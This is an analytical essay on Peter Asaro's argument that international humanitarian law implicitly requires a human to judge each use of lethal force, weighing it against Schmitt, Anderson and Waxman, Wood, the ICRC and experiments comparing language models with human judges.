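# Asaro's argument that international humanitarian law implicitly requires human judgment

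## The article, the law it interprets and the debate it entered

The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that the law of armed conflict already requires a human being to judge each use of lethal force, though no treaty states this explicitly. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) finds the requirement implicit in the rules on whom and what soldiers may attack, and concludes that nobody may give a machine the authority to initiate lethal force. Even if a computer could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, Asaro would have it advise the soldier, who would still decide.

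Asaro is a philosopher of technology who has also worked in artificial intelligence and robot vision, and he came to the subject as a campaigner. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. In their mission statement, they asked governments to start discussing a ban on armed autonomous unmanned systems and declared that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". ICRAC is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose journal published Asaro's article. Until then, most of the argument had been about whether machines could obey the law of war and who would answer for their mistakes. Asaro wanted a basis for a ban that would hold even if engineers solved the technical problems.

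### The law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides, whichever of them started the war. States have written much of it into treaties, above all the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the detailed rules on attacks. The rest is customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. It binds even states that never signed the relevant treaty.

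The United States, which Asaro calls the leader in many of these technologies, is not a party to the Protocol. Michael Schmitt, a lawyer then at the US Naval War College, became one of the main defenders of the legality of autonomous weapons. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) treats the Protocol's central targeting rules as customary law, and therefore as binding on the United States anyway. Defenders and critics of these weapons therefore largely agree on which rules apply.

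Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier but not a civilian farming in the next field. If the farmer fires on the troops, he loses his protection for as long as he takes a direct part in the fighting, known in law as "direct participation in hostilities". If an attacker is in real doubt about someone's status, he must treat that person as a civilian.

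An attack on a proper target can still be illegal. The proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Schmitt gives the example of a strike on a command post that will probably kill five civilians. The strike may gain a great deal early in the war but much less once the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat, so the same five deaths are more likely to be excessive then. The test depends on what the attacker reasonably expected when he decided to strike. If he reasonably expected five deaths and fifteen people died, he has not broken the rule, provided that five was not excessive.

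The law also requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, including calling the attack off if it proves disproportionate. Suppose an army wants to cut the power to an enemy headquarters. If hitting the transmission lines would work as well as bombing the substations and endanger fewer civilians, the army must hit the lines.

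Military necessity is harder to classify. Under the US army's Lieber Code of 1863, it covers measures that are indispensable for securing the ends of the war and are otherwise lawful. An army can plead necessity for blowing up a bridge to stop an armoured column, but not for burning the crops in a province the enemy has already left. Schmitt regards necessity as a foundation of the whole body of law rather than a separate rule. Asaro lists it with distinction and proportionality as a principle that implicitly requires human judgment.

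Article 36 of Additional Protocol I adds a duty that applies before any fighting begins. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, intended use rather than every possible misuse. They mainly ask whether it is unlawful per se, meaning that the law forbids every use of it. Biological weapons are unlawful per se, even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a civilian. Schmitt relies heavily on this distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses.

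The United States carries out such reviews although it is not a party to the Protocol. *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, by the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012), reports that these reviews have led US military lawyers to reject some proposed weapons, including blinding lasers. Asaro argues that because Article 36 covers a new "means or method", a state that adds autonomous targeting or firing to an approved weapon must review it again. He also asks how reviewers could test such a system at all, since nobody can foresee how it will act in a complicated and ambiguous situation.

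International human rights law, the other body of law Asaro draws on, protects individuals against states in both peace and war. It includes the right not to be killed arbitrarily. Under it, a police officer who shoots a suspect has to justify that particular shot by the danger of the moment, whereas IHL generally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier because he is an enemy soldier. Asaro takes from IHL the claim that the targeting rules presuppose human judgment, and from human rights law the rights to life and due process. Due process entitles a person to have a decision against them made, explained and open to challenge under fair procedures. From these he concludes that authority to initiate lethal force may not pass to an automated process (the non-delegation duty).

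Because the argument draws on human rights law, it also applies well beyond the battlefield. Asaro extends the same principle to policing, crowd control, border control and the guarding of prisoners, and suggests that similar arguments might count against automated decisions on arrest, deportation or eviction.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Asaro's definitions of an autonomous weapon system differ slightly. He first defines it as any system that can select targets and use potentially lethal force on them while no human directly supervises it or takes a direct part in the decision. A few pages later, he defines it as an automated system that can initiate lethal force when no operator, controller or supervisor has made a "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" to do so. The later version is stricter, because a person who watches a screen while a machine picks its targets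 is supervising it but has not made a specific decision about any of them. This version fits the rest of the article better, so an autonomous weapon system, in Asaro's sense, is one that can select targets and initiate lethal force without a specific, deliberate human decision.

To say where in an attack that decision falls, he borrows the US Air Force's "kill chain", which divides an attack into six steps:

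1. find a possible target
2. fix its position
3. track it
4. target it, which means selecting it for attack
5. engage it
6. assess the result

Engineers can automate much of the targeting process without producing an autonomous weapon system. Software that scans video for vehicles, or follows one down a road, still leaves the decision to kill with a person. Asaro considers a system autonomous if it performs either the "target" or the "engage" step independently of direct human control. He applies the same test to what soldiers call "human on the loop", in which a person oversees one or more largely automated systems. If the machine chooses and fires while the person only watches, he counts it as autonomous, even though the arrangement seems to fall between direct control ("human in the loop") and full autonomy.

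The definition concerns how a person or machine decides to use a weapon, not the weapon itself. Asaro points out that this is new in arms control. Earlier treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects, or with weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Under his approach, the same missile fired at the same truck can be acceptable if an officer decided to fire it and forbidden if a program did.

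It also explains why he writes "autonomous weapon system" and not "autonomous weapon". The parts need not be in one machine. A computer almost anywhere in the world could use pictures from a surveillance drone to direct a strike by a guided weapon in a third location. None of the three would look like a killer robot to an inspector, but they would be an autonomous weapon system if they were connected with no human intervening.

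Remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper fall outside the definition. They can take off, land and circle a point by themselves, but a human controls every decision to target and to fire.

Mines fit Asaro's definition of autonomous weapons less neatly. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and the soldier who buried it made no decision about that person. It meets the part of the definition about initiating force without a human decision much more clearly than the part about choosing targets, because a pressure plate hardly "selects" anything. Asaro calls mines and other victim-activated traps "precursors" and does not dwell on them. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, puts antipersonnel mines at one end of a spectrum of autonomy and human beings at the other, but warns that someone who thinks of autonomous weapons as merely sophisticated mines may find it hard to see why they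 are controversial.

Among existing systems, missile defences fit best. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range. According to *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, current versions can identify and attack oncoming missiles, rockets, artillery fire, aircraft and surface vessels by themselves, using set criteria. Aircraft and vessels usually carry people, so the force is potentially lethal even if the usual target is a missile. Patriot, a land-based missile defence system, can also select and engage targets by itself, though its operators can override it. Under the stricter wording, both would seem to be autonomous weapon systems when they operate this way. Asaro names neither, but he mentions "anti-ballistic missile defences", along with reactive armour and supervisory systems, as borderline cases that a treaty might cover or exempt.

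Other writers classify these weapons differently. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it includes systems that a human supervises. Anderson and Waxman therefore count both Patriot and Phalanx as autonomous weapons already in service in their later paper, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Schmitt agrees about Patriot but uses Phalanx as an example of a merely "automatic" defence. People can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist because they define the term differently, even if they agree about what each machine does.

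Asaro argues that keeping a human in the process is necessary but not enough. He imagines a poorly trained person who presses a button to approve each target on a list streamed to a screen. Without time, training and relevant information, such a person "may be no better than an automaton". In his view, the human who decides must be able to deliberate and be accountable for the result.

Asaro wants a treaty built on the principle that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives in each use of force. Negotiators would work out the detailed definition of the systems the treaty forbids. Because he thinks the law already contains this principle, he describes the treaty as clarifying and codifying it. His reasons for codifying it are mostly practical. A clear line would stop a gradual slide towards automated killing and steer investment towards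 technology that helps humans decide well. He does not expect perfect compliance. He grants that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions may not have ended the use of either, but says they have made the weapons harder to produce at a profit and more costly to use.

### Who was answering whom

The order of the exchange between Asaro and the military lawyers affects how much weight the lawyers' replies should be given. It was not a simple sequence in which Asaro made a case and the lawyers then answered it.

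Anderson and Waxman came first, with a draft dated 5 April 2012 that *Policy Review* published that December. They argued that autonomous weapons were inevitable and would arrive in small steps, and that the United States should build norms from existing law instead of accepting a ban. They expected several objections, including the moral one that it is simply wrong to take the human out of the firing loop. They wrote that this objection was difficult to address "since it stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or ...".

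Asaro quotes that passage and replies that the principle does not stand alone, because it is already implicit in IHL and in the structure of law itself. Much of the second half of his article answers the same essay point by point. Anderson and Waxman had already cited an earlier paper of his on robots and just war in their draft, along with ICRAC's campaign.

Two documents in November 2012 then drew far more attention. Human Rights Watch, together with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and maintained that such machines appeared incapable of following the law. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the source of the American definition. (Anderson and Waxman date it 21 November; Schmitt's footnote has 2 November.)

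Schmitt published his reply on 5 February 2013. Although its subtitle refers to "the critics", it responds throughout to Human Rights Watch and does not mention Asaro in the text or its 102 footnotes. Schmitt may not have been able to read Asaro's article. The journal issue is dated Summer 2012, and Asaro last checked his links that June, but Sharkey's companion piece in the same issue, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2013), went online only on 4 March 2013. If Asaro's article came out at the same time, Schmitt's reply was already a month old. Schmitt was mainly rebutting a claim about what machines will be able to do, and he did not consider whether his points also apply to Asaro's central claim, which is about what machines are permitted to do.

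Anderson and Waxman also did not answer the article when they expanded their essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, in April 2013. They cite two of Asaro's older papers but not the one that replies to them. They kept the sentence about a moral principle that one either accepts or rejects almost word for word, and added further reasons for rejecting the principle. In May, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) published a longer article making the same argument as Schmitt's reply, that the law might prohibit some conceivable systems outright and others only when someone uses them unlawfully. Anderson and Waxman later wrote *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict* with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, and *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017) as a pair.

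## Does applying the rules of targeting take human judgment?

Asaro does not number his premises, but the part of Asaro's article that finds a human-judgment requirement in IHL amounts to this:

1. The targeting rules are not a sorting procedure that puts every person and object into the right category.
2. Anyone who applies them to a real situation therefore has to interpret both the rule and the situation.
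3. IHL does not give that person a calculation to carry out. It imposes a duty to think about what each available course of action might cost in lives and property.
4. The rules address human beings, because their authors assumed that human beings would do the fighting.
5. IHL therefore presupposes a human being who judges each use of lethal force.

His opponents accept some of this. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) wrote that subjectivity "permeates" the application of these rules, and they doubted that machines would be able to make such evaluations in the foreseeable future. They disagree with Asaro's conclusion, especially the word "each".

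### The shopkeeper on the roof

Asaro's main example is the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on when a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities and so loses protection. Under the guidance, the civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm (threshold of harm), cause that harm directly (direct causation), and be designed to help one side at the other's expense (belligerent nexus).

Suppose a shopkeeper stands on his roof, watches an army convoy approach and talks into his mobile phone. The call meets the threshold of harm if he is giving the convoy's position to a mortar crew, because that is likely to damage the army's operations, but not if he is telling his sister to keep her children indoors. For direct causation, the harm must follow in one causal step, or the call must be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes it. Directing the mortars meets this test, but mentioning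 to a cousin in the insurgency that convoys usually come on Tuesdays probably does not. The nexus can be missing even if he is organising violence, for example if the soldiers have been murdering residents and he is calling his neighbours to defend the street. He is then protecting others against violence that IHL prohibits, and he remains immune from attack.

All these calls look the same from the air. Whoever decides whether to shoot him has to know something about the mortar crew's tactics, the language he is speaking and what happened in the street last week. Asaro also notes that the Red Cross called its tests guidelines, not rules, and he takes this as a sign that they are meant for a moral agent who can interpret them. This is weak evidence, because the Red Cross cannot make binding rules and would have had to call them guidance anyway.

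In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood answers cases like this with the rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. A cautiously programmed weapon would therefore not fire at the shopkeeper. It would fire only at people who are visibly taking part in the fighting, for example by pointing a rifle at friendly troops, and Wood thinks software can recognise that.

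This does answer the claim that a machine would have to classify the shopkeeper correctly. But the visible cases can also be hard. A man pointing a rifle at soldiers may be defending his family from looting and murder, in which case the nexus is missing even though he looks the same as someone taking part in the fighting. A weapon that holds its fire in doubtful cases still has to detect which cases are doubtful.

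Asaro's premises rest on distinction and proportionality, and he writes mostly about distinction. He deals with proportionality in a few sentences, arguing that the attacker weighs lives against military objectives, that none of these has a fixed value, and that weighing them partly sets their values. He gives no argument about military necessity, the third principle he names, and the body of the article mentions it only once, in a list. He could have argued that a soldier must ask whether he needs to kill an enemy he could capture. But lawyers disagree about whether IHL requires this, and Schmitt thinks that necessity adds nothing here because the other rules already forbid strikes that bring no military advantage.

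### Chess and the ethical governor

Asaro expects defenders of autonomous weapons to point to chess, where computers beat the best human players after decades of failed predictions. He replies that chess has well-defined rules that need no interpretation during a game. In law, precedents and established standards guide a decision without strictly determining it, and the right way to apply a rule can change within a single day of the same conflict.

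The contrast is outdated as a forecast about computers, because language models now interpret legal texts and argue for competing readings of them, which Asaro suspected no algorithm could do. His second premise still stands, because it concerns what applying the law involves, whoever does it. But if machines can interpret, the need for interpretation doesn't by itself show that a human must do it, and the argument depends much more on the premise that the rules are addressed to human beings.

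The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the most ambitious proposal for automating compliance with IHL, an "ethical governor". Programmers would translate the law, the military's rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints. The governor would check each action the weapon proposed and block any that violated these constraints. Arkin argued that such a weapon might obey the law better than soldiers do, partly because it could sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to.

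Asaro doubts that the law can be translated into a program without changing its meaning. To test an attack for excessive civilian harm, for example, a programmer would have to define "excessive" in terms a computer can use, which would replace an open question with a narrower one. Asaro compares this to how AI research changed the idea of intelligence. People reduced a complex skill to a specific task, built a computer that did the task better, and so changed what they meant by the skill. He does not want people to redefine morality in the same way to suit a weapon.

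He also objects to treating the soldier and the robot as "black boxes" and calling whichever makes fewer legal errors the more ethical. Counting errors can show whether a machine performs acceptably, but not whether it should make the decision. Asaro concedes that he needs an argument in principle on that point, because without one the difficulties of interpretation might only mean that programmers need more time.

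### Schmitt's objections

Schmitt mainly objects that Human Rights Watch confuses unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. His example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing them at cities was illegal. They were still lawful weapons, because Iraq could use them against troops in open desert or against very large bases.

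He applies the same reasoning to autonomy. Even a system that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful if its users send it only where there are no civilians and can confine it to that area. They might use it against tanks in a remote desert, or from warships on the open sea far from shipping routes. A system designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful per se unless its sensors and software were good enough to distinguish civilians from fighters.

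Where civilians may be present, Schmitt wants humans to set the limits in advance. The law forbids an attack if doubt about the target would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, but not merely because some doubt exists. Software could assign values to what the sensors detect, lowering the likelihood that someone is a fighter if the person is the size of a child and raising it if the person is firing a weapon. Humans would decide how much doubt should stop the attack, and could tolerate more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet district. Schmitt admits that building such a system would be "highly challenging".

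He treats proportionality similarly. Humans could decide beforehand the maximum expected civilian harm that destroying a tank would justify, and program it into the weapon. The figure would have to be conservative, and operators would have to be able to adjust it as the war changed. The software might also raise it for a concentration of tanks or a tank moving towards the front. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting.

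Schmitt answers the complaint that no program could foresee every situation by arguing that no soldier can either. The law holds both to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection. He also cites two cases in which people made the fatal mistake. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close enough to see two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, but mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

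Asaro never claims that people make fewer mistakes than machines, so these disasters do not refute him. But the Vincennes counts against his suggestion that a superior machine should advise a human instead of deciding, because the people in charge of that ship acted on a wrong answer even though the machine's answer was right.

### Where the judgment enters

A hypothetical example shows how much the two accounts differ. At 06:00 a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to hunt tanks along 20 kilometres of road for six hours. She limits expected civilian deaths to one for a strike on a lone tank and three for a strike on a group of four or more tanks heading for the front.

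| Time | Target | Expected civilian deaths | Her limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Lone tank near a farmhouse | 1 | 1 | Fires |
| 09:00 | Five tanks heading for the front, beside a village | 3 | 3 | Fires |
| 10:00 | Lone tank next to a clinic | 4 | 1 | Holds fire |
| 11:30 | Lone tank near another farmhouse | 1 | 1 | Fires |

On Schmitt's account, the commander exercised human judgment before launch. She decided how many civilian deaths destroying a tank would justify that morning, and that her figures would stay valid on that road for six hours. The aircraft only compares its estimates with her limits. As Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, a human has turned a qualitative judgment into numbers, which the software uses as "shut-down criteria". A court would ask whether a reasonable commander who knew what she knew at 06:00 would have sent the aircraft.

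On Asaro's account, a person has to make a decision about each of the four targets at the time. The computer's estimates could inform that person, but a decision made at 06:00 could not replace the one required at 11:30.

Suppose that at 11:00 the enemy began a general retreat. The last tank is worth much less than the first, so one civilian death may now be excessive. The table still has the figures from 07:00, so the aircraft fires. If the commander could still contact the aircraft, Schmitt and Thurnher would expect her to lower the limit or call off the attack. If she could not, they concede that the decision to use such a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it operates after the last human input. But letting it operate for six hours might still have been reasonable. In that case nobody broke the law, even though nobody judged the strike that killed the civilian at the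 second farmhouse.

Her limits also apply to each strike separately, so they don't limit the total expected deaths for the mission. That total was five for the three strikes, and strikes on twelve lone tanks could have brought it to twelve. Whether she had to weigh the total depends on whether the mission legally counts as one attack or several.

### Whom the duties bind

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duties to verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, as Asaro's fourth premise requires. But they may plan and decide hours or days before anyone is killed, and the phrase does not require another person to approve each engagement afterwards. A law can address people without requiring them to carry out every step themselves, as tax law does when it lets taxpayers leave the arithmetic to software.

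Wood writes that IHL "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment", and the US Department of Defense takes the same position in its Law of War Manual. On this view, a weapon does not have to apply the rule of distinction itself, any more than a hand grenade does, provided that its user knows enough about what the weapon will do.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality*, gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and destroys them. Whoever launches it does not know which radars it will hit, but the commander who authorises the launch knows that it will attack only radars that fit its programming, within a certain area and a limited time. The commander can therefore assess proportionality beforehand. Crootof would not extend this reasoning to long unsupervised missions or to unfamiliar territory, where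 the weapon might respond unpredictably.

Wood goes further and argues that an autonomous weapon cannot carry out an attack. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and he argues that only agents can act. In his view, the attack is the human's act of deploying the weapon, and everything afterwards is the execution of a process, like the flight of a shell.

Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with up to ten civilians inside, where the military advantage would justify as many as twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a broom as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Since the law requires attackers to choose the feasible means that does the least harm to civilians, Wood concludes that they would have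 to use the drone. If he is right, existing IHL sometimes requires attackers to use a weapon that Asaro thinks it implicitly forbids.

The conclusion depends on treating the whole building as the target. If the drone picks out a secretary holding a telephone and shoots her, then on Wood's account nobody has attacked her, and her death is incidental to an attack on the command centre, just as if the bomb had killed her. That is plausible for one building and one short operation, but much less so if the "target" is every enemy fighter in a city and the drone stays there for a month.

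### How large one attack can be

Asaro's best reply, which he does not develop himself, starts with the point that if a commander can satisfy the law by judging an attack in advance, the law's protection depends on how much killing counts as a single attack. A commander who approved every strike in a province for the next year would be setting a policy, and could not seriously claim to have weighed any one strike's civilian harm against its military gain.

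Several rules weigh against such a wide reading. An object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 57 requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive, which presupposes that somebody may be able to notice. Article 51 forbids bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. These rules all limit how far the human judgment can be from the violence in time or space, but none requires the judgment to be made at the moment and place of the violence. A commander who fires a long-range missile, for example, may have no way of calling it back.

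Military practice does not establish a legal requirement for human judgment either. Asaro quotes the British air commander Sir Brian Burridge, who expected the last person in the chain to make the final assessment of proportionality. One officer's view does not establish customary law, and states have used weapons such as the Harpy and automatic ship defences without that final assessment.

The Red Cross has since adopted much of Asaro's language. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) says that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions "presuppose context-specific human judgement", and that humans cannot delegate their legal determinations to machine processes. It allows humans to make those determinations before they activate the weapon, but they must assess every strike it might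 carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and account for foreseeable changes. The Red Cross thinks this is possible only under strict constraints, and especially difficult if the targets are people, whose status can change rapidly before a strike.

This is a more defensible reading of existing law than Asaro's. It requires a human to judge each attack, and it limits how much an attack can include. Those limits may rule out using a weapon that seeks out people in a crowded city unless a human decides on each target, which would match Asaro's result. But they readily allow a human to decide in advance to let a gun shoot down missiles at sea. The Red Cross itself asks states for a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently predict, ban those designed or used to target people, and restrict all others.

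Other lawyers have looked elsewhere for the missing support. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a Columbia human rights law journal, points out that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A sniper may decline a lawful shot at a frightened conscript, whereas the aircraft in the example above fires at every tank within its limits. The article places great weight on this human capacity to act beyond the letter of the law. Automation could remove that capacity, even if the weapon never broke a rule. But Asaro's conclusion requires a legal duty to consider holding fire, and a soldier's freedom to hold fire does not establish one.

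Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, supply one. They treat modern warfare as an exercise of executive power by states against individuals, and so as subject to the basic principles of administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. They consider the most important of these principles to be the obligation to exercise proper discretion. An official who must exercise discretion generally cannot adopt a fixed rule and refuse to consider the case in front of him, which is close to what the commander did at 06:00. But this duty comes from the law on how states may treat individuals, and a military lawyer can accept all the targeting rules without accepting that the duty applies on the battlefield.

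## Can authority to kill be delegated to a machine?

Asaro's own argument from how states may treat individuals starts with the courts. No legislator can foresee every case, so a legal system needs people to work out whether a rule fits the facts. Judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries share this work, and appeal courts review it. Under the heading "Justice cannot be automated", he describes due process as the right to have this deliberation made publicly accountable. A person can question the rule and whether it should apply to him, and can appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding".

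Suppose a camera fines a driver for entering a bus lane, and he appeals because he was making way for an ambulance. A program could handle the appeal if its designers had thought of ambulances. But the next driver may have swerved around a child, and the one after that may argue that the lane should not exist. On Asaro's view, these drivers are entitled to have their appeals heard by a person, who can consider reasons that nobody wrote into the rules.

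Asaro also makes the stronger claim that human judgment is "constitutive" of justice. A program that predicted everyone's vote perfectly could name the winner of an election, but nobody would have voted. Similarly, he thinks a program that always reached the right verdict would not have given anyone a trial.

Asaro then turns to the army, where authority to use force passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and a human being holds both the authority and the responsibility at every level. A colonel who delegates a decision to a captain must still supervise him, and the captain must answer for what he does. A machine cannot answer for anything, so Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate the authority to it. He adds that a killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that nobody can guarantee this without human control, supervision and responsibility. The resulting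 non-delegation duty binds individuals and states, in peace and in war, and requires a human to determine that lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case".

Due process, though, concerns what the state owes the person it acts against, while the chain of command concerns what a commander may do with her own responsibilities. A sniper who thinks carefully before shooting an enemy two kilometres away has respected the chain of command without giving the enemy a hearing.

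### Machines as judges

Asaro claims that no known computer system can consider incompatible legal perspectives and draw insight from them. He also wrote that most attempts to automate administrative justice had made it much worse. He further argues, as a matter of principle, that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for the human who decides about a person's rights. Experiments can't test this principle, but they can test his claim about what computer systems can do, which is less plausible now than when he made it.

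In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, a pattern similar to that of law students. The judges' decisions had been affected by sympathy but not by precedent, and no change of prompt made GPT-4o decide as they did.

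The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described another experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less.

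Some legal scholars still think language models are unfit to judge. Paar (2026) argues that they lack the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". Their conclusion leaves open whether later models could be fit, whereas Asaro's principle would exclude them permanently.

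None of these experiments tested a model on applying the rules of targeting. A judge or a model reads a file of facts that somebody has already established, but the hard part of deciding about the shopkeeper on his roof is finding out what he is doing. *Large Language Models and International Law* calls for more empirical research on what the models can do in international law generally.

The results are also a problem for Asaro's claim about arbitrary killing. If two defendants did the same thing and one fares better because he seems nicer, that is a fairly good example of an arbitrary decision, and it was the humans who tended to decide that way. Posner reads the results differently. He thinks applying rules strictly may be a weakness, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. But even on his view, human judgment can be arbitrary. Asaro could reply that human judgment is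 necessary to avoid arbitrary decisions, though not sufficient, because only a person can be responsible for the reasons behind a decision.

Posner partly supports that reply. He says an AI system can produce a plausible legal argument, but it is unclear whether the argument describes what led to the decision. When the arguments are evenly balanced, he would rather have a person "flip the coin so we can argue about it". However, he also thinks judges' published reasons often differ from how they really decide. The better reason to prefer a judge is therefore that people can hold her to account, whether or not her explanation is accurate.

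### Performance and the "package"

Anderson and Waxman reject the claim that killing requires human judgment as a matter of principle. They complained that one either accepts this principle or does not, and Asaro replied that it is already present in the law. Their 2013 essay also offers the rival principle that any weapon that selects and fires at targets must be capable of meeting the requirements of the laws of war, whatever mechanism does the selecting. They argue that consistent behaviour at a specified level of performance is what matters morally, and that the "package", human or machine, is secondary. They treat human virtue in war as a means of protecting people, so they would prefer a machine if it protected people more reliably.

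They expect driverless cars and robot surgery to change people's attitudes. People who come to trust these machines because they are safer may object to an army that refuses to use similar technology. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a driverless car is not supposed to hit anyone and a patient agrees to the operation. People can trust a machine with a dangerous task without accepting that it may choose whom to kill.

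Anderson and Waxman's humanitarian objection is harder to answer. If autonomous weapons turn out to be more discriminating than the alternatives, a ban will have led to avoidable civilian deaths. If the ban also covers research, nobody will find out what protection the world has given up. Anderson and Waxman say supporters of a ban must take responsibility for this risk.

Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill thirty civilians by mistake, and machines doing the same job would kill ten. Asaro's reply shows that his principle may be more than a private intuition, but it does not explain why the law should keep the principle if twenty more civilians would die as a result. Courts do uphold some principles despite the harm that can follow. They exclude a confession that the police obtained by torture, even if it is true and a guilty man goes free. But that rule protects the people whom the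 police might torture, whereas requiring human decisions in the town would put the civilians at greater risk, and many of them would presumably choose the machines.

Asaro's best answer is that nobody has to make this choice. If a machine can distinguish civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, the soldier can consult it. Remote control would also help, because an operator far from the fighting feels less of the fear and stress that cause mistakes. An army could even require both the soldier and the machine to approve every shot. A civilian would then die by mistake only if both were wrong about her, so there would be at most the machines' ten deaths, as long as the same shots were considered. Requiring both approvals would also address the problem of the USS Vincennes, whose crew acted against correct information from their computers.

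Requiring human judgment would delay attacks and miss some opportunities to strike lawful targets, which might prolong the fighting and endanger the army's own soldiers. When a missile is a few seconds from a ship, a person may not have time to review the decision to fire at it. An enemy may also jam the link to a distant operator, and Anderson and Waxman expect armies to respond by making the weapon independent of that link.

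Armies have also used advisory systems in ways that leave very little human judgment. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a press investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One source said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) describes a similar pace in the American Project Maven, where a person might authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour. Asaro would reject both practices because he requires enough time and information for real deliberation. His solution therefore works only if armies agree to attack more slowly than their machines allow.

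Critics of autonomous weapons worry that no individual could stand trial for a machine's mistake. Anderson and Waxman reply that criminal trials are only one way of enforcing the law of war. They argue that the law has its greatest effect when it binds a whole state or armed group in how it plans operations, reviews weapons and sets its rules of engagement. They think it would be wrong to give up real reductions in harm just so that there is always a person to blame. Some individuals would remain accountable anyway, including those who design or deploy a weapon with gross carelessness, and computer code may leave a clearer record of their choices than a soldier's memory would.

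Asaro agrees that states should answer for these weapons. But he also argues that a human must make the decision to kill, and paying compensation afterwards does not fulfil that duty. Anderson and Waxman's point about state responsibility is therefore much more effective against the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible than against the claim that a human must decide.

### A right to a hearing

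A more basic problem for the due-process argument is that nobody gets the hearing Asaro wants to protect from automation before an attack in war. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier because of his uniform, even if the enemy is a cook who hates the war and has never fired a shot. Civilians get no hearing either. An attacker may strike a command post knowing that this will probably kill a cleaner who has done nothing wrong, provided the attack is proportionate.

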